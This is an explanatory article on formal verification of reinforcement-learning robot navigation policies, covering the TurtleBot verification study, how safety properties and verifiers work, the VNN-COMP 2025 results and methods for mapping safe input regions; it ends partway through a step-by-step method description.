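# Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning in robot navigation: what verified safe sets can and cannot promise

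## What does a learned navigation policy do, and what does it mean to call some of its inputs safe?

Robot navigation is the task of moving a robot to a target without hitting anything. The classical method is to build a map and plan a path through it. In *mapless* navigation, the robot instead follows a rule that turns the current sensor readings and the direction of the target into the next movement, and repeats this until it arrives. Over the past decade, researchers have increasingly obtained this rule by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts itself to increase the total. The resulting rule is a neural network, and nobody can tell by looking at its weights whether the robot will ever hit an obstacle.

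Formal verification answers such questions by proof instead of trial runs. It can prove that a small network never outputs a forbidden action for any sensor input in a given set, even when the set is infinite. Engineers often call such a set of inputs "safe", but the proof covers only the network's outputs, which is less than the word suggests.

### A robot with nine inputs and three actions

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, worked with the TurtleBot 3, a research robot 19 cm tall with a base of about 14 by 18 cm. Its lidar uses laser beams to measure the distance to the nearest object in each beam's direction. The policy receives nine inputs, each between 0 and 1. Seven are lidar readings, taken 30° apart across the half-circle in front of the robot and cut off at one metre, so a reading of 0.3 means 30 cm. The other two give the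 angle and distance of the target.

The network has two hidden layers of 16 units each between its input and output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and replaces a negative result with zero (the "ReLU" function). The network outputs three scores, for forward, left and right, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. Forward moves it 5 cm, and left and right turn it 30° on the spot. The network then runs again on new sensor readings. It has fewer than 500 adjustable numbers. Earlier work on the same task used 64 units per layer, and Amir and colleagues chose 16 partly because a small network is quicker to verify.

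A trained network of this kind is a *policy*, and the nine numbers it receives are its *observation*.

### Why training gives safety only on average

The reward at each step, in the TurtleBot study, was

$$r_t = 3\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) - 0.001,$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the target after step $t$. Progress earns something and every step costs a little. Reaching the target adds 1, a collision subtracts 1. Training ran in a simulator built on a game engine, and it adjusted the weights so as to raise the expected sum of rewards, with each reward multiplied by 0.99 for every step that passes before it arrives. The recipe is still in use: *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) trains a lidar policy with a reward for progress, plus 10 for arrival and minus 10 for a collision.

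A policy can sometimes earn more expected reward by risking a penalty of this sort than by avoiding it. Suppose a detour reaches the target in 60 steps without any risk, while a gap between two boxes leads there in 40 steps but with a probability $p$ of hitting a box at step 20. Counting only the final rewards, the detour is worth $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$ and the gap $(1-p)\times 0.67 - p \times 0.82$. The gap is worth more whenever $p$ is below about 8%. A penalty of 10 lowers that threshold to 1.4% and a penalty of 100 to about 0.15%, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same warning for a penalty of 100 and adds that the penalty can also fail because the designer scaled it wrongly or because the network estimates future reward poorly in situations that training rarely visited.

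Other methods take collisions out of the reward and count them separately, as a *cost*. Training then looks for the highest return among policies whose expected cost per episode stays within a budget. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. Because the limit applies to the average, a policy can meet it and still far exceed the budget in some episodes. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy with cost 0 in 90 episodes and cost 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost of 10 is within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten reaches four times that budget. They also measured policies trained with five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. In the worst tenth of episodes, the cost averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average. A clear exception was the algorithm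 CPO on the easiest comparison task, where its mean cost was 19 but its worst-tenth cost was 139. It collected only about a ninth of the return that the best policies reached.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) objects to the budget itself, because any positive limit permits some unsafe behaviour, and for catastrophic failures there is no meaningful acceptable amount. Better training does reduce violations. On a simulated car task, the method in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) violated the constraints in 0.48% of episodes, compared with 47% for CPO, but on another task it still violated them in 4.9%. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) conclude that policies from this family of methods may do well in experiments but carry no formal guarantee. These methods are usually said to guarantee safety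 "in expectation", but Tetteh and Fleming note that the common way of enforcing the budget does not ensure that a neural network meets it even on average.

Trial runs cannot rule out unsafe behavior either, at least not in the numbers that robotics laboratories can manage. *DUGM-R* (2026) tested a learned controller on the same model of TurtleBot in eight unfamiliar indoor scenes, with 24 runs per method. The best variant collided once, which, if the runs are independent, is compatible with a true collision rate anywhere from 0.1% to 21%. Amir and colleagues kept only the 780 policies that had succeeded in at least 96% of training episodes. For 752 of them, a verifier still found an input on which the policy drives at an obstacle.

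### The observation is not the state

Amir and colleagues, like much of the field, call the nine numbers the "state" of the environment. That word is better kept for the actual situation of the robot and its surroundings. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) distinguishes the state from the observation in a simulated navigation task. The policy receives 37 numbers, including 32 noisy laser distances, but never the robot's true position. Four of the twelve obstacles move, and the observation does not include their speed.

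Two different situations can give the network the same inputs. Suppose the TurtleBot is in the middle of a passage 60 cm wide, facing along it, with the target three metres straight ahead. From left to right, its beams read 0.30, 0.35, 0.60, 1, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.30. In a second passage of the same width, the target is again three metres ahead, but behind a wall that closes the passage after 1.2 m. The centre beam has a range of one metre, so it still reads 1, and the other six beams hit the side walls at the same distances. All nine inputs are the same in both passages. The network is a fixed function without memory, so it chooses the same action, although one passage leads to the target and the other is a dead end. If a person walking towards the robot took the place of the wall, the difference between the two states would matter in under a second.

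Roboticists call this *perceptual aliasing*. *Loop Closure Prioritization for Efficient and Scalable Multi-Robot SLAM* (2022) describes it in lidar maps, where a robot mistakes two separate places for the same one, and reports that long corridors have particularly few distinguishing features. A short sensor range makes the problem worse. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Automatic Curriculum Learning for Mapless Navigation* (2022) capped its lidar range at 1.5 m, and most beams returned the maximum. Memory is a partial remedy, which *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) traces to work of the early 1990s. The mapless navigation policy received three earlier frames along with the current one but still performed poorly when it started facing well away from its goal.

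A proof about observations holds in every building because it doesn't depend on a particular floor plan. For the same reason, it must treat two states the same if they produce the same nine numbers.

### A safety property in numbers

A *safety property* is a set of inputs together with the outputs that are allowed on it. Number the laser readings $x_0$ to $x_6$ from left to right, let $x_7$ be the target's angle and $x_8$ its distance, and let $y_0, y_1, y_2$ be the scores for forward, left and right. The property that Amir and colleagues name "forward collision" then reads:

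- something stands close in front: $x_3 \in [0.135,\ 0.185]$
- the other six directions have room: $x_0, x_1, x_2, x_4, x_5, x_6 \in [0.2,\ 1]$
- the target may lie in any direction, but not right beside the robot: $x_7 \in [0,\ 1]$ and $x_8 \in [0.2,\ 1]$
- allowed outputs: $\max(y_1, y_2) \ge y_0$, so that forward does not win.

The sensor sits in the middle of the robot, so the robot's body keeps every obstacle at least 13.5 cm from the sensor, which sets the lower bound. The upper bound of 18.5 cm adds 5 cm, the length of one forward step. A robot that moves forward from inside this interval collides within two steps. A reading of 20 cm leaves enough space for any of the three actions.

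Here both sides are free. For "obstacle ahead, free to the right, so do not go forward", the lower bound on the three left-hand beams drops from 0.2 to 0.135, because something may now stand there too:

$$x_0, x_1, x_2 \in [0.135,\ 1], \quad x_3 \in [0.135,\ 0.185], \quad x_4, x_5, x_6 \in [0.2,\ 1],$$

with the target inputs and the allowed outputs as before. The new set contains the old one, so a proof for it is worth more and is harder to get.

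Small choices in such a definition can change its meaning considerably. In their actual checks, Amir and colleagues counted a violation only if the score for moving forward beat the others by a certain margin. They wanted to compare three training algorithms whose scores have different scales, so they set a separate margin for each, larger than three quarters of the gaps between best and second-best score sampled from 100 episodes. This is reasonable for a comparison, but it guarantees much less than "never goes forward". A policy that passes may still drive at the obstacle if forward wins by less than the margin, and most of the policy's ordinary decisions are that close.

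The size of the input set also matters. The forward-collision box takes up about 1% of the volume of all possible nine-number inputs. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone boat near a coastline. The boat must not steer left when three of its sensor readings lie in narrow intervals, such as 0.1 to 0.2, and four lie between 0.9 and 1. That box takes up about a quarter of a millionth of the volume of its seven-dimensional input space. Both requirements are full safety properties, and a proof of either may appear in a summary as "verified safe".

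Nor does either property require the robot to get anywhere. A TurtleBot that turns left for ever satisfies "do not go forward" perfectly.

### Four things called a "safe set"

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. By one common definition its state is safe because it touches nothing, but with hard braking, at 8 m/s², it would need about 125 m to stop. Being clear of obstacles now is different from being able to stay clear, but the literature uses "safe set" for both, and for two other concepts.

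| Set | What belongs to it | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified input set | observations on which the policy provably picks an allowed action | the network and the safety property |
| Collision-free states | situations in which the robot touches nothing at this moment | the positions and shapes of robot and obstacles |
| States with a way out | situations from which some choice of actions avoids a collision for ever | the above, plus speed, brakes and the movement of others |
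| Invariant set | collision-free situations that the robot, under the policy it really has, never leaves | all of the physics, plus the policy |

Hao and colleagues and *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) use "safe set" for the collision-free states. In *Safe Value Functions* (2021), the largest safe set consists of the states from which the system can avoid failure indefinitely, which control theorists call the viability kernel. Hobbs and colleagues reserve the term for an invariant set, and they insist that safety in this sense is a property of the closed loop of controller, machine and surroundings, so it is undefined without a controller.

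For the TurtleBot, some of these differences are small. It moves 5 cm at a time and then stands still, so among motionless objects it can avoid a collision from almost every collision-free state by continuing to turn on the spot. This no longer holds when people are walking around the room. An escape route also helps only if the policy takes it. A car that is far enough from a wall to stop in time will still crash if its policy brakes too late, so Hao and colleagues define a separate "feasible set" for each policy.

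Every invariant set of the kind in the table lies within the set of states with a way out, which in turn lies within the set of collision-free states. The verified input set does not fit into this order because it contains sensor readings, while the other three contain situations in the world. Moving from one kind of set to the other requires an argument about which situations produce which readings. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues move from readings to situations when they remove the unsafe regions from a policy's input space and use what remains as the safe set of a barrier function, a device for keeping a robot within an invariant set.

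### The general form of a guarantee

Every guarantee for a learned policy $f$ has, once everything is written out, the same form:

$$\text{provided that the assumptions } A \text{ hold:}\quad f(x) \in Y \ \text{ for every } x \in X.$$

$X$ is the set of inputs and $Y$ is the set of allowed outputs. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses nearly the same notation but defines $Y$ as the set of *unsafe* outputs, even though $Y$ contains the safe outputs in its navigation example.

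Papers often leave the assumptions $A$ unstated, and broader claims need more of them. A claim about the network alone assumes only that the network on the robot is the one the verifier examined and that it picks its highest-scoring action. The second assumption needs care, because two of the three training algorithms in the TurtleBot study produce policies that choose actions at random with learned probabilities, and Amir and colleagues treated these policies as deterministic for the proof. To conclude that the robot will not hit the box in front of it, we must also assume that the laser registers the box, that the reading falls within the stated interval, and that a forward step really measures 5 cm. A claim about a whole journey needs assumptions about everything else that moves. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs significantly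 from that model.

The following sections explain how a proof can cover all of $X$ and how far $X$ can extend, then what $Y$ would have to require for a safe journey and what the robot does outside $X$, and finally which of the assumptions in $A$ hold for a real robot.

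## How is it proved that a policy acts safely on a whole set of inputs?

The forward-collision box contains infinitely many observations. A computer can run the TurtleBot's small network on a billion of them, about ten values for each of the nine inputs, but this doesn't show what the network does on the observations in between. A *verifier* is a program that analyzes the formula the network computes to determine whether the network acts safely on every observation in the box.

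### One question, two answers

A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a description of the *forbidden* outputs. For forward collision, an output is forbidden if the forward score $y_0$ is higher than both turning scores, $y_1$ and $y_2$. The verifier searches for an input in the set that produces such an output.

If any input in the set makes the policy violate the safety property, the verifier returns SAT, short for "satisfiable", along with such an input as a counterexample. If none does, it returns UNSAT, and the property holds for every input in the set.

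Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network once on the counterexample. An UNSAT answer usually comes with no comparable evidence, so the engineer has to trust the verifier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a report on an annual contest between verifiers, describes a longer-term goal of requiring tools to provide a checkable proof with every UNSAT answer.

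A verifier is *sound* if it never returns UNSAT when a counterexample exists. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns SAT or UNSAT. *Falsification* methods only search for counterexamples. They are good at finding bugs, but *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) points out that they guarantee nothing. A search that finds no counterexample may have missed one.

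### A proof by hand

Take a network with a single input $x$ between 0 and 1, and let

$$y = 0.1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

be the margin by which "turn" outscores "forward". The forbidden outputs are those with $y < 0$.

The simplest method replaces each number by an interval and calculates with the end points. Because $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5. The smallest conceivable $y$ is then $0.1 + 0 - 0.5 = -0.4$ and the largest is $0.1 + 1 - 0 = 1.1$. This range contains both allowed and forbidden values, so it decides nothing. Cutting the input interval at 0.5 and repeating the calculation on each half gives better bounds:

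| Inputs | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | Bounds on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.4 to 1.1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 1.1 |

On both halves $y$ is at least 0.1, so the answer is UNSAT and the property holds for every $x$ from 0 to 1.

The first attempt failed because $-0.4$ combines a first term of 0, which requires $x = 0$, with a second term of 0.5, which requires $x = 1$. Interval arithmetic does not account for the fact that both terms depend on the same $x$, but the resulting error shrinks as the intervals get smaller. The location of the cut also matters, because a cut at 0.25 leaves a right-hand piece with a lower bound of $-0.15$, and the proof then needs a second cut.

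If the whole range of outputs given by the bounds is allowed, the box is safe. If the whole range is forbidden, every input in the box is a violation, and this is the only case that Marzari and colleagues count as "violate" in their definition of the bound-based method. If the range contains both allowed and forbidden outputs, the box may be safe or unsafe, so a verifier would be unsound if it treated the box as safe just because the range is not entirely forbidden. A sound verifier has to split the box again or return "unknown".

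If the constant is −0.1 instead of 0.1, the bounds on the left half become −0.1 to 0.4, which is again undecided. But running the network at $x = 0$ gives $y = -0.1$, which is a counterexample, so the answer is SAT. Verifiers combine computing bounds and testing inputs in much the same way. NNV, one of the competition tools, first tries a fixed number of sample inputs and starts computing bounds only if none of them violates the property.

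### Why no verifier is always fast

The toy network needed one cut, but a network with more inputs and units can need far more. There is reason to think that no algorithm will always avoid this, since verification includes a logic problem known to be very hard.

In that problem, called 3-SAT, each clause of a formula joins three statements by "or", for example "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", and the task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that all clauses hold. A ReLU network can express this with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the example clause, $\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - c)$ equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The sum of such terms over all clauses is zero only if the whole formula holds. To rule out inputs such as 0.5, the network also computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ for each variable $x$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive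 in between. Asking a verifier whether some input makes all these terms zero is the same as asking whether the formula has a solution.

So a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such formula, and nobody has found a method that is fast on all of them. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, however. Computer scientists call problems with both features NP-complete. Marzari and colleagues trace the hardness result to the 2017 paper on Reluplex, one of the first verifiers for ReLU networks. The 2025 competition included 100 networks that their proposer built in this way from random formulas, half of which had a solution, to test whether tools give the right answer.

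NP-completeness describes the worst case, and most single-step queries on the TurtleBot's network took only seconds. But it also means that a small change in the query can increase the running time from seconds to days, and that nobody can guarantee in advance how long a proof will take.

### Solving constraints and propagating bounds

Verifiers fall roughly into two families. One treats the network as a system of equations. Each ReLU is either *active*, when it passes its input on unchanged, or *inactive*, when it outputs zero. Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a linear function, and a linear-programming solver can check whether the network can produce a forbidden output.

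In the toy network, the first ReLU is active for all $x$ from 0 to 1. If the second is inactive, then $y = 0.1 + x$, which is negative only when $x$ is below $-0.1$, outside that range. If the second is active, then $y = 0.6$. Neither case allows a negative $y$, so the answer is again UNSAT.

The TurtleBot policy has 32 ReLUs, so there are up to $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, combinations of active and inactive units, but a solver does not normally check them all. Reluplex starts with only the linear equations, repairs the ReLUs whose values come out wrong, and splits the problem into cases only when repairs fail. Marabou, the verifier used in the TurtleBot study, began as a new implementation of Reluplex with its own linear-programming engine, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). Marabou also computes bounds beforehand, which often show that a unit is active or inactive throughout the box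 and so does not need to be split into cases.

The other family refines the interval calculation. Instead of two numbers, it bounds each ReLU by two straight lines. For $x$ between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ never rises above the line $0.5x$, which touches it at both ends. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = x$ in this range,

$$y \;\ge\; 0.1 + x - 0.5x \;=\; 0.1 + 0.5x \;\ge\; 0.1,$$

and the property follows without any cut. The lines keep the connection between the two terms that intervals lose.

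Many lines can bound the ReLU from below, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ is at least $\alpha(x - 0.5)$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 gives the upper bound $y \le 1.1$, and a slope of 1 gives $y \le 0.6$, which is exact. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts such slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds, and the α in its name refers to these slopes. If the bounds are still too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases. The β refers to how it uses each case's conditions to compute new bounds. Alternating between bounding and splitting is called *branch and bound*.

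A tool can split either the inputs or the phases of the ReLUs (active or inactive). Halving the range of each of the TurtleBot's nine inputs once gives 512 boxes, and halving each range twice gives 262,144, so splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs. The competition tool PyRAT splits inputs for small problems and ReLU phases for larger networks.

The families now overlap. α,β-CROWN, which came first in the 2025 competition, hands some small networks to an exact solver, and NeuralSAT, which came second, is a constraint solver that uses bounds to rule out cases. When the organisers allowed a tiny tolerance for rounding errors, α,β-CROWN had the top score on all 16 benchmarks of the main track. Marabou is not among the seven ranked tools. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on linear bounds with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. Marzari and colleagues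 compared tools on small policies for standard control tasks and likewise found that bound propagation scaled better than exact solvers as the number of queries grew. They still recommend constraint solvers for debugging, where an engineer wants a concrete counterexample.

### Large networks, small input sets

The networks in the 2025 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the difficulty of verifying a network depends as much on the size of the input set as on the size of the network.

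| Benchmark | Parameters | Input set |
|---|---|---|
| cersyve: safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | all states within given limits, 2 to 6 dimensions |
| ACAS Xu: turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 | ranges of 5 flight variables |
| ViT: small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | changes of 1/255 in each pixel value |
| MetaRoom: indoor camera images | 466,000–7.4 million | camera movements of, for example, 0.01 mm |
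| VGGNet16: image recognition | 138 million | small changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The table lists questions that researchers have posed, whether or not a tool answered them. For networks with a few thousand parameters, they ask about whole regions of situations, while for camera images they ask about the immediate neighbourhood of single pictures. Results for such neighbourhoods do not add up to a statement about a robot driving through a room with a camera, because a single 5 cm step of the TurtleBot is 5,000 times as long as a camera movement of 0.01 mm. The TurtleBot's policy has fewer than 500 parameters and nine inputs, which puts it among the more favourable cases for verification.

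Better hardware and algorithms have made verification faster. The 45 ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, and the original checks of their properties took from seconds to days, with some never finishing. VNN-COMP 2025 allowed 116 seconds for each check. MATLAB has had an interface to α,β-CROWN since release R2026a, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates it on the same networks. VNN-COMP scheduled its next contest for July 2026, so the tools may have improved since these results.

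Policies with memory remain difficult to verify. Memory would help a robot tell apart situations that produce the same nine numbers, but the policy's output then depends on a hidden state as well as the observation. Most existing methods write the network out for a fixed number of steps and then check it like a network without memory. Marzari and colleagues explain that a stronger guarantee would require working out which hidden states a robot's history can produce. A verifier that allows too many may return counterexamples that could never occur. They also count transformers, the architecture behind language models, as an open problem, partly because attention, unlike a ReLU network, is not piecewise linear.

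### Verifiers can be wrong

A program that implements a sound algorithm can still have bugs. The competition therefore included SoundnessBench, a set of queries with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find. The correct answer to every query is SAT, so a verifier that returns UNSAT probably has a bug.

In the main track, Kaulen and colleagues recorded five answers from NeuralSAT and two from CORA that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had none, and SobolBox had 55, but SobolBox relies on sampling and does not claim to be sound. These counts are probably too low. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a violation only if a tool produced a working counterexample, so a false claim that a property holds (UNSAT) could go unnoticed if no tool found one. The organisers are considering judging future contests by the known answers where these exist.

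They also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer and satisfied it on another, because the machines rounded differently. When they accepted counterexamples that missed by at most one millionth, the number of wrong answers rose to 17 for NeuralSAT, 20 for CORA and 437 for SobolBox. A difference of a millionth in a score hardly matters in itself for a robot, but these cases show that a proof in exact arithmetic may not hold on the robot's processor. A verifier needs to allow for rounding, as PyRAT's developers say theirs does.

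### The 780 TurtleBot policies

Amir and colleagues say their TurtleBot study, posted in 2022 and published in 2023, was the first to show that verification can find and filter out flawed learned policies for real robots. They trained 780 policies, 260 with each of three algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO), by running each algorithm from 52 random seeds and saving a policy at five stages of each run. All 780 passed the 96% threshold in training, so there was no obvious reason to prefer one to another.

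Each policy then went through six queries, 4,680 in all across the policies, with a limit of 12 hours per query. Three of the six concerned collisions, with one for forward collision and one each for an obstacle on the beam 30° to the left and 30° to the right of centre. The robot is wide enough to hit an obstacle on either side beam when it drives straight on.

The remaining three queries concerned loops, in which the robot stays safe but never arrives. Proving that a policy always reaches its target would require a map, so Amir and colleagues looked for the simplest ways of getting stuck: alternating between right and left turns, turning left in a full circle, and turning right in a full circle. Because the policy has no memory and the surroundings don't move in these queries, a robot that returns to an earlier observation must repeat the same moves forever.

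A query about several steps has to link each observation to the next. In general this is hard without a map, because the verifier doesn't know what the lidar will see from a new position. Turning on the spot is an exception. The beams are 30° apart and each turn is 30°, so after a right turn the seven readings move along by one place:

$$(l_1, l_2, \dots, l_7) \;\to\; (l_2, l_3, \dots, l_8).$$

Only $l_8$ is new. The target's distance stays the same, and its angle changes by one twelfth of a full circle. A full turn takes twelve steps, so the query contains twelve copies of the network, with 384 ReLUs in total. The theoretical number of phase combinations rises from about 4 billion for one copy to about $4 \times 10^{115}$ for twelve.

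| Algorithm | Policies with a collision violation (of 260) | Collision violations found by Marabou (of 780 queries) | The same, found by gradient attack | Policies with an alternating loop | Full-turn loops found (of queries decided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 765 | 405 | 260 | 112 of 250 |
| Reinforce | 256 | 761 | 671 | 145 | 125 of 407 |
| PPO | 236 | 600 | 345 | 214 | 56 of 452 |
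| Total | 752 | 2,126 | 1,421 | 619 | 293 of 1,109 |

Only 28 of the 780 policies passed all three collision queries, and two passed all six. PPO did best on collisions but worse than Reinforce on alternating loops. High success in training barely predicted which policies would pass.

More training did not reliably help either. Amir and colleagues checked whether a policy that was free of full-turn loops at one stage of training remained so at later stages of the same run. They counted 21 cases in which the policy lost this property with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce, and one with PPO. An UNSAT answer holds for one fixed set of weights, so any further training requires a new proof.

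Verification takes much longer as the number of steps grows. Single-step queries usually took seconds, two-step queries minutes and twelve-step queries hours. The 9.6% of queries that reached the time limit were all twelve-step queries. They made up about 29% of the twelve-step queries, and more than half of those for DDQN policies. The percentages that Amir and colleagues give for full-turn loops leave out the unanswered queries, so they could be too high or too low.

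### What a gradient attack misses

Amir and colleagues also tested the collision properties with a gradient attack, the standard low-compute alternative to verification. The attack starts from one input and repeatedly changes it slightly in the direction that most favours the forbidden action. It found 1,421 violations, a third fewer than the 2,126 found by the verifier.

The toy network shows how an attack can fail. With the constant at −0.1 and $x$ now running from 0 to 1.2, the property is violated near $x = 0$, but $y$ stays at 0.4 between $x = 0.5$ and $x = 1.2$. An attack that starts in the middle, at $x = 0.6$, has no slope to follow, so it doesn't move and misses the violation.

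The comparison somewhat favoured the verifier, though. Each attack started once, from the centre of the box, and took 40 steps of 0.01, so it could not change any input by more than 0.4 and never tried target angles in the outer tenth at either end of their range. In the 2025 competition, one image benchmark's proposers used 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each to weed out easy violations. An attack on that scale might well have found many of the missing 705. It could not have produced any of the 214 UNSAT answers, because failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists.

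### The check on the physical robot

Amir and colleagues tested on a real TurtleBot some policies that had failed verification. They report that the robot collided or got stuck in loops, as expected from the counterexamples. They show some of the runs in a short video but don't give the number of trials or a success rate.

These runs are still useful evidence. A counterexample consists of nine numbers, and the violations could have depended on combinations of readings that never occur in a real room, or on an error in how the queries described the robot. The experiments rule out both possibilities for the cases shown, but they do not test the UNSAT answers.

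### The two policies that passed

Both survivors were trained with PPO, but one is much more cautious than the other. To measure this, Amir and colleagues repeatedly changed the limit on the front beam and used the verifier to check whether the policy could still choose "forward". One survivor may drive forward once an obstacle straight ahead is slightly more than 42 cm away. The other never does so when the obstacle is closer than 88 cm, and its lidar reaches only one metre. A robot this cautious may fail to reach a target near an obstacle.

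The six UNSAT answers prove less about the two surviving policies than "never collides and never loops". On all inputs that the three collision queries cover, the score for "forward" never exceeds both turning scores by more than 4.821, the margin that Amir and colleagues set for PPO policies. For the loop queries, they divided this margin by the number of steps, which gives 2.41 for the alternating loop and 0.40 for the full turns. Neither policy is therefore proved safe from a collision or a loop in which the wrong action wins narrowly.

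The queries do not cover some other situations at all. If the robot faces a flat wall 15 cm from its sensor, the front beam reads 0.15 and the beams 30° to either side read $0.15/\cos 30° \approx 0.173$. Every collision query requires all beams but one to read at least 0.2, so none applies. These queries cover a wall straight ahead only at distances between 17.3 and 18.5 cm. A policy could therefore approach a wall in steps from 25 to 20 to 15 cm, drive into it, and still pass all six queries. The measurements of caution suggest that neither survivor would do this, since both stop much earlier, but the collision properties alone do not exclude it.

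The loop queries also assume at least 20 cm of space on every beam. They cover three patterns of turning, but not a robot that endlessly alternates two right turns with two left turns, or one that drives in a circle. No query established that either policy reaches its target, or that choosing a safe action at each step keeps the robot safe for the whole journey.

When a policy fails, the verifier returns SAT and stops at the first counterexample, so the result doesn't show whether the policy is unsafe in a tiny corner of the box or in most of it. To find out, a verifier has to keep splitting the box after it finds a violation and record which of the smaller boxes are safe and which are not.

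## How is the safe part of the input space mapped, and how certain is the map?

Networks that receive the same SAT verdict can differ widely in how much of the input set is unsafe. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, ran several networks on a million random inputs each to estimate how much of the input set violates the property. Among three networks for which a verifier returns SAT, the estimated share was 0.15% for one ACAS Xu aircraft network, 2.65% for another tested on the same property, and 44% for a mapless navigation policy.

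### How much is unsafe, and where

Two problems go beyond the verdict. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of all inputs in $X$ on which the policy $f$ gives a forbidden output:

$$\Gamma = \{x \in X : f(x) \notin Y\}.$$

The *counting problem* is to find the size of $\Gamma$. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) expresses this as a *violation rate*, the size of $\Gamma$ divided by the size of $X$. An engineer can use this number to rank policies that have all failed. The *enumeration problem* is to find the set itself, usually as a list of boxes. An engineer can use the list to decide where to collect more training data, and a shield can use it to determine when to step in. Other researchers call this computing a *preimage*, the set of all inputs that a network maps to given outputs.

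Any complete verifier can solve both problems by checking whether each box contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. The algorithm marks a box unsafe if it contains no safe input and safe if it contains no violation. If the box contains both, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats the checks on each half.

The toy network from the previous section, with its constant set to −0.1, violates its property for $x$ below 0.1. Repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1 gives safe pieces from 0.5 to 1, 0.25 to 0.5 and 0.125 to 0.25, an unsafe piece from 0 to 0.0625, and a mixed piece from 0.0625 to 0.125. The safe pieces cover 0.875 of the true safe length of 0.9. Further halving shrinks the mixed piece but never removes it, because no halving lands exactly on 0.1. To terminate, the algorithm therefore needs a smallest box size, or inputs rounded to a fixed number of decimals.

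The border between safe and unsafe is a single point with one input, but an eight-dimensional surface with nine. If the algorithm cuts each input's range into 16 parts, this surface can pass through $16^8$ boxes, or about 4.3 billion. In the counting experiments, an exact counter took between three and four hours on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. With five or ten inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

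### Why both problems are harder than a verdict

The previous section turned a logical formula into a network that has a violating input exactly when the formula has a solution. In the version that Marzari and colleagues use, each solution corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violating inputs also counts the solutions. Counting a formula's solutions is a standard *#P-hard* problem (pronounced "sharp P"). A fast algorithm for any #P-hard problem would give a fast way to count the solutions of every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Enumeration is at least as hard as counting, since the sizes of the non-overlapping boxes it lists can be added up to get the total.

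Even approximating the number of violations is hard. An estimate that is always within, say, a factor of two of the true count must be zero exactly when there are no violations, so computing it would also answer the verifier's NP-complete question. Practical methods therefore accept a small probability of error.

Plain random sampling estimates the violation rate well, but it doesn't divide the input set into safe and unsafe parts. Sampling the million inputs behind the 2.65% figure took half a second, and by Hoeffding's inequality the estimate is within 0.2 percentage points of the true rate with 99% confidence. The counting paper's randomised method, CountingProVe, repeatedly cuts the box so that the sampled violations fall evenly on both sides, and keeps one side at random. It then counts exactly in the small box that remains and scales the result up. For the same network, it took four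 hours and placed the rate between 2.35% and 5.22%, also with 99% confidence.

### ε-ProVe, step by step

The method in *Enumerating Safe Regions*, called ε-ProVe, uses random samples to draw the map. It proceeds as follows:

1. Add an output to the network that gives the margin by which an allowed action beats the forbidden one. For forward collision this is $\max(y_1, y_2) - y_0$.
2. Take a box, draw $n$ inputs from it uniformly at random, run the network on each, and note the lowest and highest margin.
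3. If the lowest margin is zero or more, label the box safe. If the highest is negative, label it unsafe. Otherwise the box is undecided, so cut it in two and return both parts to the queue.
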